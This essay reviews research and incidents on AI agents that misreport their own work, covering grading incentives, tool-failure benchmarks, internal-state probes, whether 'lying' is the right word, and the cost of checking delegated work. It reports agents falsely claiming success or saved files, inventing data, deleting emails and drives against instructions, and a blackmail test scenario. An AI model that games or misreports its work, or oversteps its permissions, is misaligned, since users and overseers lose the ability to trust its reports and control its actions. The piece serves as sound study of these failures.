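Rewards for apparent success can encourage agents to misreport their actions, and scoring can also encourage models to state false facts when they don't know the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI made the argument about false facts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a chance *g* of being right therefore earns *g* points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing.

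A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a guess is worth *g* − (1 − *g*)*k* on average, which is above zero only when

*g* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

With a penalty of 3 points, guessing pays only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

The same formula applies to an agent that has failed a task and must write a report. Let *d* be the chance that the grader detects a false claim of success. An undetected false claim earns one point, a detected one loses *k* points, and an honest admission earns nothing. The chance of getting credit is 1 − *d* instead of *g*, so with a penalty of 3 points, false claims score higher on average than admissions whenever the grader catches fewer than 25% of them. With no penalty, they score higher unless the grader catches every one.

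A lucky guess about a fact earns the point because it is true, at least if the grader has the right answer, while a false report earns it because the grader believes it. A harsher penalty for wrong answers is therefore enough to discourage guessing on a quiz, but it does little to discourage false reports if the grader reads only the final message and *d* is close to zero.

Even this difference shrinks when people rate factual answers without looking them up. Smyth and colleagues cite studies in which raters judged assertive answers to be more factual even when they weren't, and in which training on human ratings made models more convincing without a matching gain in correctness. A false factual answer, like a false report, can therefore earn a reward by fooling the grader. This also makes it harder to apply Liu and colleagues' proposal to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that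 don't come from incentives. If tests reward guessing, that rule might exclude many invented citations along with the misreports.

### Failures that return no error

A simpler cause of some misreports may be that the agent got no sign that its tool had failed. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* with 1,024 questions about fictional company records, such as the balance of a bank account. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to call a tool to get the answer, but the tool always returned either an error or the status "ok" with a missing or garbled value.

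The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if the model gave a value without warning that it might be unreliable, or declined to answer for an invented reason, such as not having permission to see balances. The main analysis covers the 688 questions that the tool should have been able to answer. The rate of dishonest answers was 10.17% with a neutral prompt, 14.10% with a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and 24.67% with the standard prompt from CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents. The type of failure affected the rate much more than the prompt did.

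| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers, neutral prompt | Dishonest answers, prompt to rely on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| "ok", with the value redacted | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| "ok", with a corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| "ok", with outdated information or an unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| "ok", without the field needed | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| "ok", with an empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| "ok", with the response cut off | 8.1% | 3.5% |
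| A server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| A timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |

When the tool reported its failure, the model almost always told the user. Some of the failures that the tool did not report were still obvious. A person who asks for a balance and receives the word "REDACTED" can see that the lookup did not work. The rates also combine invented values with answers that repeat the unusable value, such as telling the user that the balance is "#Zx!!". That is a bad answer, but a user would notice it more easily than a made-up balance of $4,182.30.

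A made-up balance is both a hallucination and a misreport, because it is false about the account and implies that the lookup worked.

A further experiment suggests that the model could usually recognize the silent failures. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to begin each answer with a line saying whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and to choose "FAILED" for errors, empty results, redacted values and the like. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a named way to report failure, lowered the rate only to 6.54%. The researchers conclude that the crucial factor was the lack of a permitted alternative to answering. They also found that the standard prompts of nine agent toolkits contained no instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

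Every result in the benchmark was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject good results. Most of the tests also used a single model, and a related model from the same company graded the answers.

Clear error messages don't always produce honest reports, either. In Guo and colleagues' tests with broken file-reading tools, every model sometimes hid the failure. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes an agent that ran a script to set up new machines, received errors showing that it had failed, and told the user the job was done. When Greenblatt asked later, the agent correctly said that the script had failed.

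The difference may lie in the tasks. An agent that looks up one number has little else to offer when the lookup fails, so it naturally reports the error. But if the task is to write a two-page analysis of a file, the agent can still produce something that looks like the analysis, even after an error. Error messages may therefore prevent false reports mainly on short tasks with a single result.

OverclaimBench fits this explanation less well. No tool failed when an agent skipped a file, so the agent got no error message. The lack of a message might explain a false report from an agent that missed two files out of 240, but it is a weak explanation for agents that read less than a tenth of the material and still claimed to have read everything.

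### Whether the model registers the failure

The explanations also imply different internal states when a model writes a false report. If the model failed to notice a problem, its state should look much as it would after a success, whereas a model that learned in training to hide problems may still carry a sign of the failure. Agents' behavior often fits both explanations. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tested agents in simulated physical environments, found that some reported success after making no progress. These agents may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to stop, and the test could not distinguish the two.

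Some of those agents also failed to report real successes. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 attempts but never reported success in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. A reward for apparent success doesn't easily explain this. The model seems to have been bad at recognizing when it had finished, which would produce both false reports of success and missing ones.

Asking the agent is another possible test. Greenblatt found that when the model was asked whether it had completed all of its instructions, it typically answered no right away. This shows that the information was available in its context, but not that the model was using it when it wrote the report. The question may have prompted the model to compare its work with the instructions.

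Xu and colleagues instead studied internal representations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text. They ran three small open-weight models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, on tasks like those Guo and colleagues used. They recorded the numbers at the first step, over the last few steps, and just before the final report. They then trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the report would falsely claim success. The report's wording can't affect the prediction because all the numbers come from before the model writes the report.

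In one run, the agent was asked to download and summarize the proceedings of a 2033 physics conference, which don't exist. It wrote a summary anyway and reported that the work was complete, and the probe gave this report a risk of 0.9999. In another run, the agent disclosed that its analysis did not come from the document it had been asked to read, and the probe gave a risk of 0.0003.

The probe's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false report as riskier than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across all the runs, the probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93, depending on the model. Judge models that read the files and the transcript scored no more than 0.84.

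These scores don't show that the models registered their reports as false. All 940 unfaithful runs came from impossible tasks. The honest runs comprised 839 admissions of failure on impossible tasks and 1,431 successes on separate tasks with working tools. A probe that detected only whether the task was impossible would rank every false report above every success, but could only guess between false reports and honest admissions. It would score

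(1,431 / 2,270) × 1 + (839 / 2,270) × 0.5 ≈ 0.82.

The real probe did better, so it must also have distinguished some false reports from honest admissions. By the same arithmetic, it ranked the false report higher in at least about three quarters of those comparisons. The type of task may still partly explain this, because some obstacles led to false reports more often than others.

Two other results support the same conclusion. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's risk score was already high early in unfaithful runs, before there was much finished or unfinished work to detect. When the researchers trained the Qwen3-8B probe without any web-search tasks and tested it on those tasks, it scored 0.50, no better than guessing. Adding a few labeled examples from the new tasks raised the score to 0.84, but a probe that had learned a general internal sign of a false report should have worked without them.

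Xu and colleagues also used the probe to trigger an instruction when the risk was high, telling the agent to check its claims against what it had actually obtained and to disclose any failure. Across two models and three prompts, this reduced the average rate of false reports from 57% to 16%. The agents evidently had enough information to report honestly in most cases. The probe's contribution is less clear, because the researchers did not compare this method with giving every agent the same instruction.

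*Claim Laundering* (2026) tests more cleanly whether models register failure. It studied models that judge whether an agent's last step took effect. In one condition, the record contained the same claim of success whether or not the step had worked, so a probe could not succeed by detecting optimistic language. Probes on the models' internal states still scored 0.74 to 0.79, 0.16 to 0.24 higher than the models' own judgments. The internal states therefore contained evidence of failure that the models' outputs did not fully reflect. But the probes don't show how the models use that evidence, or why their outputs favor the record's claim of success.

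Factual hallucination shows a similar gap between what a model has learned and what it writes. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked three open-weight models trivia questions and identified the questions each model consistently answered correctly. When they put those questions in differently worded prompts, the models sometimes gave wrong answers, 9% to 43% of them with high certainty.

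To check that the models had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which here meant altering the models' internal activity to try to make their answers more factual. Steering can't supply a fact the model never learned. It reduced errors by as much as 22% on questions whose answers the models knew, and by less than 8% on questions whose answers they didn't. So if an agent's internal state contains evidence of a failure that its report omits, that alone doesn't distinguish the misreport from an ordinary factual error.

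### How far the causes overlap

The causes of the two failures overlap a good deal. Models produce plausible text when they lack information, such as a citation or the method they used to reach an earlier answer. Scoring can reward a confident guess and a confident report for much the same reason. In both cases, the model may also have the correct information but write something else.

The two failures differ most in how often the model lacks the true information. Many false facts arise because the model never learned the true ones, and prompting cannot recover them. For most misreports, the truth was in the transcript a few thousand words earlier, so a simple instruction to check the work can correct many of them. The exceptions are misreports caused by silent failures, discarded reasoning, or summaries that replace the original tool outputs, and these most resemble ordinary hallucinations.

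The evidence suggests that training causes misreports, but it is not conclusive. It includes OpenAI's account of its own model, the tendency to skip work that is hard to check, and the models that reasoned about their graders. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, grading the first on its final report alone and the second on both its report and its tool records. If the second copy reported more of its failures but invented just as many citations as the first, the two problems would have at least partly separate causes.

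## Whether "lying" is the right word

In public arguments about agents, people often confuse the question of whether a misreport is a different failure from a hallucination with the separate question of whether it is a lie. Even if no machine has ever lied, a false "I ran the tests" could deserve its own category, because it describes the agent's own work and a log can show that it is false. If machines can lie, a chatbot that has learned the right dose of a drug but gives a wrong one to please the user has lied about the world without misreporting its own actions.

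### What a lie requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement one believes to be false, to another person, with the intention that this person believe it.

An agent's final report looks like a statement, and it is addressed to the user. A strict skeptic could dispute that it is a statement, since a common account of "making a statement" requires the speaker to have beliefs about words and an intention to convey something. But people mostly argue about the other two conditions for lying, which are whether the agent believed the tests had failed and whether it intended the user to think they had passed.

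The definition doesn't require the statement to be false. In Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but that is where the comrade happens to be. The prisoner lied, although his statement was true. A misreport has to be false or misleading, whatever the speaker believes, so a statement can be a lie or a misreport without being both.

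The traditional definition also excludes silence and true statements chosen to mislead, which philosophers call palters. About a third of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench left a gap unmentioned without denying it, so they would not be lies whatever the agent believed. Some writers prefer a broader definition. One quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers any behavior whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. That would include omissions, and perhaps also false reports that training reinforced because they fooled a grader.

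### Belief and intention in a language model

Researchers who test models for lying need a way to determine what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to lie, provided its answers to related questions agree. By this standard, some agents seem to have believed that their reports were false. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had followed all its instructions, it usually answered no right away.

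Asking an agent "did you really run the tests?" changes the prompt, so the answer may reveal little about the model's state when it wrote the report. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to role-play. The paper favors a practical approach, in which researchers attribute a belief to a system if doing so helps them predict its behavior. On that approach, "the agent knew the tests had failed" is reasonable to say if it predicts, for example, that the agent will avoid discussing the tests in its summary.

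Intention is harder to establish, and researchers disagree about how to do it. For example, an agent might write "all tests pass" below output showing three failures, even though nobody told it to mislead anyone.

In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), the intention comes from the prompt. The researchers tell the model to mislead, or give it a role that encourages misleading, such as a salesperson who must sell at any cost. They then define

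P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent).

The agent's report falls outside this definition because no instruction supplied the intent. *LH-Deception* (2025) instead uses an auditor, which may call a statement deceptive only if there is a plausible intent to mislead for advantage. The paper's simulated events put honesty at a disadvantage, so it treats any untruth connected with those events as strategic. The agent's report is probably deception by that reasoning, since admitting failure would have looked worse. But almost every failed task gives an agent some reason to hide the failure, so this rule would classify nearly all overclaims as deception without any evidence from inside the model.

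*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by defining deception by its effect. It counts any output that systematically gives people false beliefs as deception, including hallucinations, and treats the cause separately. Deception is "behavioral" if it is a side effect of training. To call it "strategic", a researcher needs evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents that misleading someone would serve that objective, and selects its output for that reason. Without such evidence, the agent's report would count as behavioral deception.

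### Users, skeptics and confessions

Many users call such reports lying. Common Dreams (2026), a news site, quotes a user whose agent, CofounderGPT, kept reporting that it had fixed a dashboard bug, then invented results that made the fix appear to work. "My AI agent is lying to me and creating fake data," the user wrote.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a case that better supports the word "lying". Claude Opus 4.6 told a user that it had saved files to disk, when it had only kept their contents in its context window. The user asked it twice to verify this, and it confirmed that the files were saved. Compaction then removed the contents, and the user lost the data. Most people would say that a human assistant who did this had lied, because being asked directly gave them a chance to check and correct the mistake. But a human who answered without checking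 might only have been careless, and the summary of the case doesn't show whether the model checked.

James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argues in Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* that AI systems cannot lie because they have no intentions. He defines lying as intentionally saying something untrue to make someone believe it. He allows that people can build a system to withhold information, but says the decision to withhold it is then theirs rather than the model's. Rick Claypool of the advocacy group Public Citizen also focuses on people. He told Common Dreams that companies overstate what these systems can do and design them to seem human.

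Hendler's argument is valid, and it has the advantage of placing responsibility on people who can be held accountable. But it depends entirely on the premise that a model has no intentions, which he supports with little more than the observation that the system isn't human. The argument also has trouble with cases where a developer's grader accidentally rewarded confident reports. Neither the developer nor the model meant to mislead the user, so on Hendler's view nobody lied, even though the user received a false report.

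Users often treat an agent's confession as proof of intent. CofounderGPT's confession was ambiguous. It wrote that it had not thought of its actions as lying, and that it was rushing "so you'd stop being angry." The technology journalist Benj Edwards argued in August 2025 that people who ask a model to explain its mistakes misunderstand what a model is. The programmer Sean Goedecke makes a similar point about the Replit incident in *Do not yell at the language model*. He writes that a model produces text that suits a persona, and that its earlier messages help to set that persona. A user who keeps accusing an assistant of lying is therefore likely to get the replies of a lying assistant. Goedecke adds that extracting an admission makes further mistakes more likely, but he gives no measurements.

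This is a good reason to disregard confessions, but not to disregard the log.

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) gives a fuller argument against talk of scheming on the podcast *AI Reality Check*. Because a language model only predicts one word after another, he says, it in effect finishes a story that the prompt began. If the prompt asks for a plan, the model writes something that reads like one without checking whether the steps would achieve the goal or follow the rules. He applies this to an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The prompt contained emails about the affair and the replacement, and in Newport's view the model supplied the obvious next scene of a science-fiction story.

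Newport's account explains how a coding session could end with "all tests pass" whether or not they did. But a model also writes its true reports one word at a time, so the account doesn't explain why a report matches the test output in one run and contradicts it in another. Someone trying to prevent misreports needs to know why. Describing the mechanism also doesn't settle whether talk of goals would better predict the system's behavior.

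Newport makes an exception for coding agents, which he considers more reliable because ordinary software can compile and test the code at each step. But those checks don't verify what the agent says about the code, and much of the evidence of misreports comes from coding.

### Incidents gathered from X

Newport was responding to news coverage of the study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and looked for cases in public posts on X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. They collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a chat.

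| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first screening by an inexpensive language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 for strength of evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The count rose from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with each other was 0.70, and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This suggests that Claude scored the posts much as a person would. It isn't evidence that the incidents happened as described, because all the raters saw the same posts and screenshots.

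The incidents are also milder than "scheming" suggests. The researchers counted behavior as "scheming-related" if it was either misaligned or covert. Of the 698 incidents, 516 received the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behavior or doubts about credibility. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9.

Many of the incidents were misreports. The researchers found that deceptions most often concerned fake activities, such as an AI presenting results from trading-strategy tests it had never run. But the study can't show that misreports differ from hallucinations, because that distinction was built into its scoring instructions. The researchers instructed Claude to exclude fabrications unless they looked strategic, but listed "pretending to run commands it hasn't run" as an example of covert behavior.

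Newport objects that the study measured what people posted rather than what AI did. He attributes the rise to OpenClaw, which he says launched publicly on January 25, 2026 and let ordinary people build agents without the safeguards of commercial products. (Shaffer Shane and colleagues date its release to November 2025.) He traces the largest spike, around February 24, to a viral post by Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. She had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. Newport concludes that the spike was many people posting about one incident.

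That part of his criticism doesn't hold for the main result, because the researchers merged 112 posts about the inbox into a single incident. Newport also says the examples in the news coverage all came from OpenClaw. But one of them, about an agent that created a second agent to make forbidden code changes, closely matches a case the study attributes to Google's Gemini.

The merging was imperfect, however. The study counts two posts about Replit's deletion of a production database as separate incidents, and the deletion happened in July 2025, before the study period began. A few errors like this couldn't produce a fivefold increase, but a surge in the use of agents could, as could a famous complaint that encouraged other people to post their own. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use or changes in reporting may explain the rise, and that their method can't establish how often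 such behavior occurs.

The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the same project later logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice the number in June. The original study counted 319 in its last month, so if the project's method stayed the same, the monthly count must have fallen before rising again.

Satyen K. Bordoloi, a columnist for the technology site Sify, grants that there is some truth in the report's findings but complains that it relies more on its language than on its data. The inbox case, the most widely posted "scheming" incident in the collection, supports his complaint. The agent disobeyed its user, which is serious, but this was not a case of false reporting, because the agent later admitted that it had deleted and archived hundreds of emails and broken her rules.

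Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, which funded the study, had already warned about evidence of this kind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts relied on anecdotes until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee named Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting his signs. The researchers take the risk of scheming seriously, but they ask for control conditions and fewer mental terms that the evidence doesn't support. For confessions, a suitable control would be to accuse agents whose reports were true and count how many confess anyway.

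### How the skeptics divide

People who reject the word "lie" still disagree about whether misreports are a separate failure. Marcus treats them as hallucination in a new setting. Natalie Bidnick Andreas, of the University of Texas at Austin, similarly told Communications of the ACM that apparent deception is often just a model generating a response that sounds appropriate. Newport's argument supports a similar view, although he discusses agents' plans rather than their final reports.

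Smyth and colleagues, by contrast, separate overclaiming from hallucination without inferring any intent. Greenblatt goes further and treats false reports of success as a sign of misalignment. But few named critics of agents explicitly argue that a false report of work is both different from a false fact and worse. Researchers who measure misreports draw the distinction more clearly than commentators do.

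*The MASK Benchmark* and *Can LLMs Lie?* do distinguish lying from hallucination, but they base the distinction on what the model knows or intends rather than on whether the statement concerns the world or the model's own work. Shi and colleagues sort deceptive outputs by subject into seven categories, including claims about the world, sources, and the model's own reasoning and capabilities. None of the categories is specifically for claims about actions the model has taken.

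"Misaligned" appeals to researchers who want a serious word that doesn't imply intent. As Shaffer Shane and colleagues use it, the word can mean only that a system's actions differ from what its user, developer or deployer intended, which a researcher can establish from the instructions and the transcript. But the word covers a great deal. Their study includes a Google coding agent that misunderstood a request to clear a cache and erased a user's entire drive. Calling both this and a false "all tests pass" misaligned doesn't help anyone decide whether to improve the agent's understanding of instructions or its reports.

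### The argument without the loaded words

Each of the disputed words adds a claim to the bare statement that a report was false.

| Word | What it adds | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The agent believed otherwise and meant to deceive | Evidence of both from before or during the writing of the report |
| Cover-up | The agent made the false report to hide an earlier act | The order of events, and evidence of the purpose |
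| Panic | An emotional state caused the act | Nothing that an ordinary log contains |
| Misaligned | The agent's behavior departed from what people wanted | The instructions and the transcript |
| Hallucination | The statement was plausible but false or unsupported | A source or record to compare it with |

The critics can make their argument without the words "lie", "cover-up" and "panic": agents do work users don't watch, some of their reports on it are false, and a user who reads only the report can't tell which reports are false. Neither this argument nor the OverclaimBench counts depend on what the agent believed or intended. The user whose files Claude never saved lost the same data whatever the explanation. As *AI Deception* (2023) argues, people can observe and respond to false beliefs caused by AI before philosophers settle whether machines have beliefs and goals.

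Avoiding the word "lying" removes the blame, but it also removes the useful prediction that an agent that misleads people to reach a goal may also alter the records when it can. An agent that merely writes the usual ending to a coding session has no reason to alter them. The agents that faked tool calls while cheating on a security test show that tampering is possible, but not that ordinary misreports have the same cause. Users can check a log without deciding whether the agent lied, but designers of logging systems should assume that some agents will try to change the logs.

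Critics can make the opposite objection to "hallucination", that it makes a faulty work report sound like a harmless quirk. But an invented citation in a court filing can do plenty of damage, and Lin and colleagues use "hallucination" while stressing the harm that agents' errors cause. The word can still mislead readers about the cause of a misreport. Andreas attributes some of models' failures to information missing from their training data. That may account for an invented citation, but not for most misreports, where the truth was already in the transcript.

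The label can also affect what researchers count. In the scoring instructions used by Shaffer Shane and colleagues, a clear case of hallucination scores no more than 1 and is excluded from the results. An invented test run would therefore be excluded if Claude classified it as "making things up", but could score 5 and be counted if Claude classified it as "pretending to run commands".

*Truthful AI* (2021) offers a standard between these two labels. Under this standard, AI systems should especially avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are, roughly, false statements that a system should have been able to recognize as likely to be false. The standard covers claims about the world and about an agent's own work, and it doesn't require proof of intent. A wrong date for an obscure battle might be excusable, but a false claim to have read all 240 proofs would not be, because the agent could have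 checked it against its own tool calls.

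## Whether misreports are a reason not to delegate

Some skeptics argue that people should not give agents real work, or real permissions such as access to a mailbox or a bank account, because agents misreport what they have done. Delegating a job saves labor only if the user doesn't have to redo or inspect all of it, and these skeptics say that false reports mean the user has to inspect everything.

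Few skeptics spell out every step of the argument. Marcus (2025), in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, wrote that agents "shouldn't be trusted with your calendar let alone your credit cards". But he meant errors of every kind, not just false reports, and he expected agents to eventually become one of humanity's greatest time-savers. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports a view closer to the labor argument. Yoav Shoham, a former principal scientist at Google, told her that for most business processes the work of making agents reliable often outweighs the benefit.

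### What it costs to inspect everything

Inspecting a job can cost far less than redoing it. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, an essay from the business professor Ethan Mollick's newsletter, compares three quantities: the time *H* a person would need to do the job, the chance *s* that the agent's output is good enough, and the time *t* it takes to request, wait for and evaluate that output. If the person checks every output and does the job by hand whenever the output is bad, the average time is *t* + (1 − *s*)*H*. Delegation then saves time whenever

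*t* < *sH*.

The essay takes its numbers from GDPval, an OpenAI test that compared models with experienced professionals. The tasks took the professionals seven hours on average, and checking an answer took an hour. GPT-5.2, since replaced by stronger models, matched or beat the professionals 72% of the time. The essay puts the average saving at three hours per task, while the formula gives about four if checking is the only overhead, so the essay's figure presumably includes another hour for prompting and waiting. Either way, a person who checked every output would still save several hours per task on average. The saving can disappear on short tasks. If a task takes an hour and checking it takes half an hour, the agent has to succeed more than half the time for delegation to save any time.

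This calculation assumes that the check catches bad work. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, drop that assumption in a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it, or delegate it and check the result. In their illustrative example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If the worker catches a share φ of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, the chance of a correct result is

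0.65 + 0.35 × φ × 0.75.

This exceeds the worker's own 75% once φ is above about 0.38, so a worker who misses more than half of the AI's errors can still produce better work than they would alone. The premise that delegation is worthwhile only without full inspection is therefore false for many long tasks, but it holds when inspection means redoing the work, as when confirming that a proof review missed nothing.

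### When a check pays

Misreports don't force a user to inspect everything, either. Call a failed task that the agent reports as a success a hidden failure. With *p* again the share of tasks that the agent fails, and *f* the share of those failures that it reports as successes, the chance that a reported success hides a failure is

*h* = *pf* / (*pf* + 1 − *p*).

Let *L* be the extra loss from relying on the failed work instead of discovering the failure at once. A reliable check that costs *c* is worth making when *c* < *hL*.

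Suppose the agent fails 10% of its tasks and reports 80% of those failures as successes. Then *h* is 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8%, and a one-hour check is worthwhile if a hidden failure would take more than about twelve hours to deal with. Spending an hour checking an internal memo is probably a waste, but it makes sense for a batch of invoices if the wrong ones would take a week to sort out.

The table keeps the failure rate at 10% and changes only how often the agent admits failure.

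| Failures reported as success (*f*) | Reported successes that hide a failure (*h*) | Loss above which a one-hour check pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 8.2% | 12 hours |
| 40% | 4.3% | 24 hours |
| 10% | 1.1% | 91 hours |
| 0% | 0% | Never |

Suppose two agents each fail 10 out of 100 tasks. Checking a reported success takes the user one hour, and missing a hidden failure loses the user 20 hours. The first agent hides 80% of its failures, so it reports 98 successes, 8 of them false. The user should check them all, because that takes 98 hours and skipping the checks would lose 160. The second agent hides only 10% of its failures, so it reports 91 successes, one of them false. The user can skip the checks and lose 20 hours on average, which is 78 fewer hours than with the first agent, because the second agent reports more honestly.

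In July 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, said that "automating tasks loses its value if agents prioritize pleasing the user" over following instructions and working properly, according to *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026). An agent that always tries to please would report every failure as a success, but its work might still be useful even though its reports would be worthless. If each of the 100 tasks would have taken the user seven hours, checking them all would take 100 hours and redoing the ten failures would take 70, for a total of 170 hours instead of 700. Bengio himself said only that such behavior cancels some of the benefits.

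The rule is only as good as the user's estimates of *p* and *f*, and both values can change sharply between a trial and real use. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) added everyday hazards to tasks from AppWorld, the set of simulated personal apps that Advani also used. The hazards included messages from someone other than the user asking for a change to the task, commands that failed with an error that left it unclear whether they had taken effect, instructions planted in a record, and requests to change an app the task didn't involve. The last column below applies the formula to their results, assuming that agents report all their real successes.

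| Model | Conditions | Tasks failed | Failures reported as success | Reported successes that hide a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Clean | 3.4% | 62% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | With hazards | 44.0% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 9.2% | 67% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | With hazards | 27.5% | 77% | 23% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Clean | 40.7% | 96% | 40% |
| Kimi K2.5 | With hazards | 77.0% | 93% | 76% |

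Under clean conditions, a one-hour check of Fable's work is worthwhile only if a hidden failure would waste more than about 47 hours. With the hazards, that threshold falls to about two and a half hours. The clean figure for Fable's false reports comes from only about 21 failed runs. Lia and Dipta chose the hazards, so nobody knows how often real users meet such conditions. Still, a user who tries an agent on tidy examples could badly underestimate the risk. The Meta researcher Summer Yue, whose agent deleted hundreds of her emails, described a similar experience. According to Goldman, her setup had worked for weeks in a test inbox before it failed in the real one.

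The rate of false reports also depends on the kind of work. In the robot-control tasks of *CodeActionBench* (2026), Astra claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, far below its rate in the simulated apps. The difference is partly due to attempts that reached a budget limit before the agent had made any claim.

Real checks are also imperfect, which limits what they can justify. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyzes this for an agent deciding whether to act on stored information that may be out of date, and the same reasoning applies to a user deciding whether to rely on an agent's work. Suppose *h* is 8% and the check gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the work is good or bad. After the work passes, the chance of a hidden failure is still about 1%. If the user could do the job correctly by hand in ten hours, relying on the checked work is not worth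 the risk when a failure would lose the user more than about 1,000 hours. In that case even a pass would not justify using the agent's work, so the user should skip the check and do the job by hand.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on whose loss is counted. In the example from Huang and colleagues, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, but the worker bears the full effort of checking. A rational worker will therefore skip some checks that the employer would want. In their model, a small difference in a worker's ability to spot errors can also be enough to switch the worker from checking the AI's output to simply passing it on.

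### Permissions and delayed repair

The rule assumes that the user can check before the loss occurs. That assumption fails when an agent has permission to send, pay or delete, because reading a log can't recall a payment or restore a file that had no backup. According to Nolan, the investor Matt Shumer said in July 2026 that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had erased nearly every file on his Mac. He had loosened the agent's usual safety restrictions. An honest report would not have restored the files. In the tests by Lia and Dipta, the hazards raised the share of runs with an irreversible effect outside the task from 1.5% to 20.0%. Such harm is a reason to withhold permissions from an agent that makes serious mistakes, even if its reports are truthful.

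False reports add to the harm when there is still time to repair it. Advani contrasts them with crashes and refusals, where the customer knows that something went wrong. A customer who reads that a refund has gone through stops asking for it, and the order stays open. If the damage grows each day, the loss increases for as long as the customer believes the report.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026 they ran agents on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine with an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

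Natalie Shapira asked a colleague's agent to keep a made-up password secret. The agent agreed but then revealed in a public channel that it had a secret. She asked it to delete the email containing the password. It had no tool for deleting email, and after she kept pressing, it suggested resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and confirmed when it double-checked. The agent wiped the email setup on its own machine and claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner then checked the mailbox on the website of Proton, the email provider, and found the message still there.

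The agent did carry out the reset, but its claim about the result was false. If the password had been real, Shapira might have put off changing it. The owner could check the mailbox in seconds, but Shapira presumably could not, since it wasn't hers.

The false account also spread. The next day the agent posted "Nuclear options work" on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and another agent listed it as an offender for having "accessed and deleted" confidential information. Shapira and colleagues warn that when an agent misstates its results, it "produces a false record of system state" that people and other software may then rely on.

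OpenClaw's maintainers rejected the study. OpenClaw Report's *The Premise*, a page sympathetic to the project, reports their objections that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one user, that the study has no comparison with similar systems, and that the researchers created the weaknesses they reported. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, and they did not try to estimate how often agents fail. Some details are also uncertain. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* reports that a conversation between two of the agents lasted at least nine days, while the study's website now puts it at about an hour.

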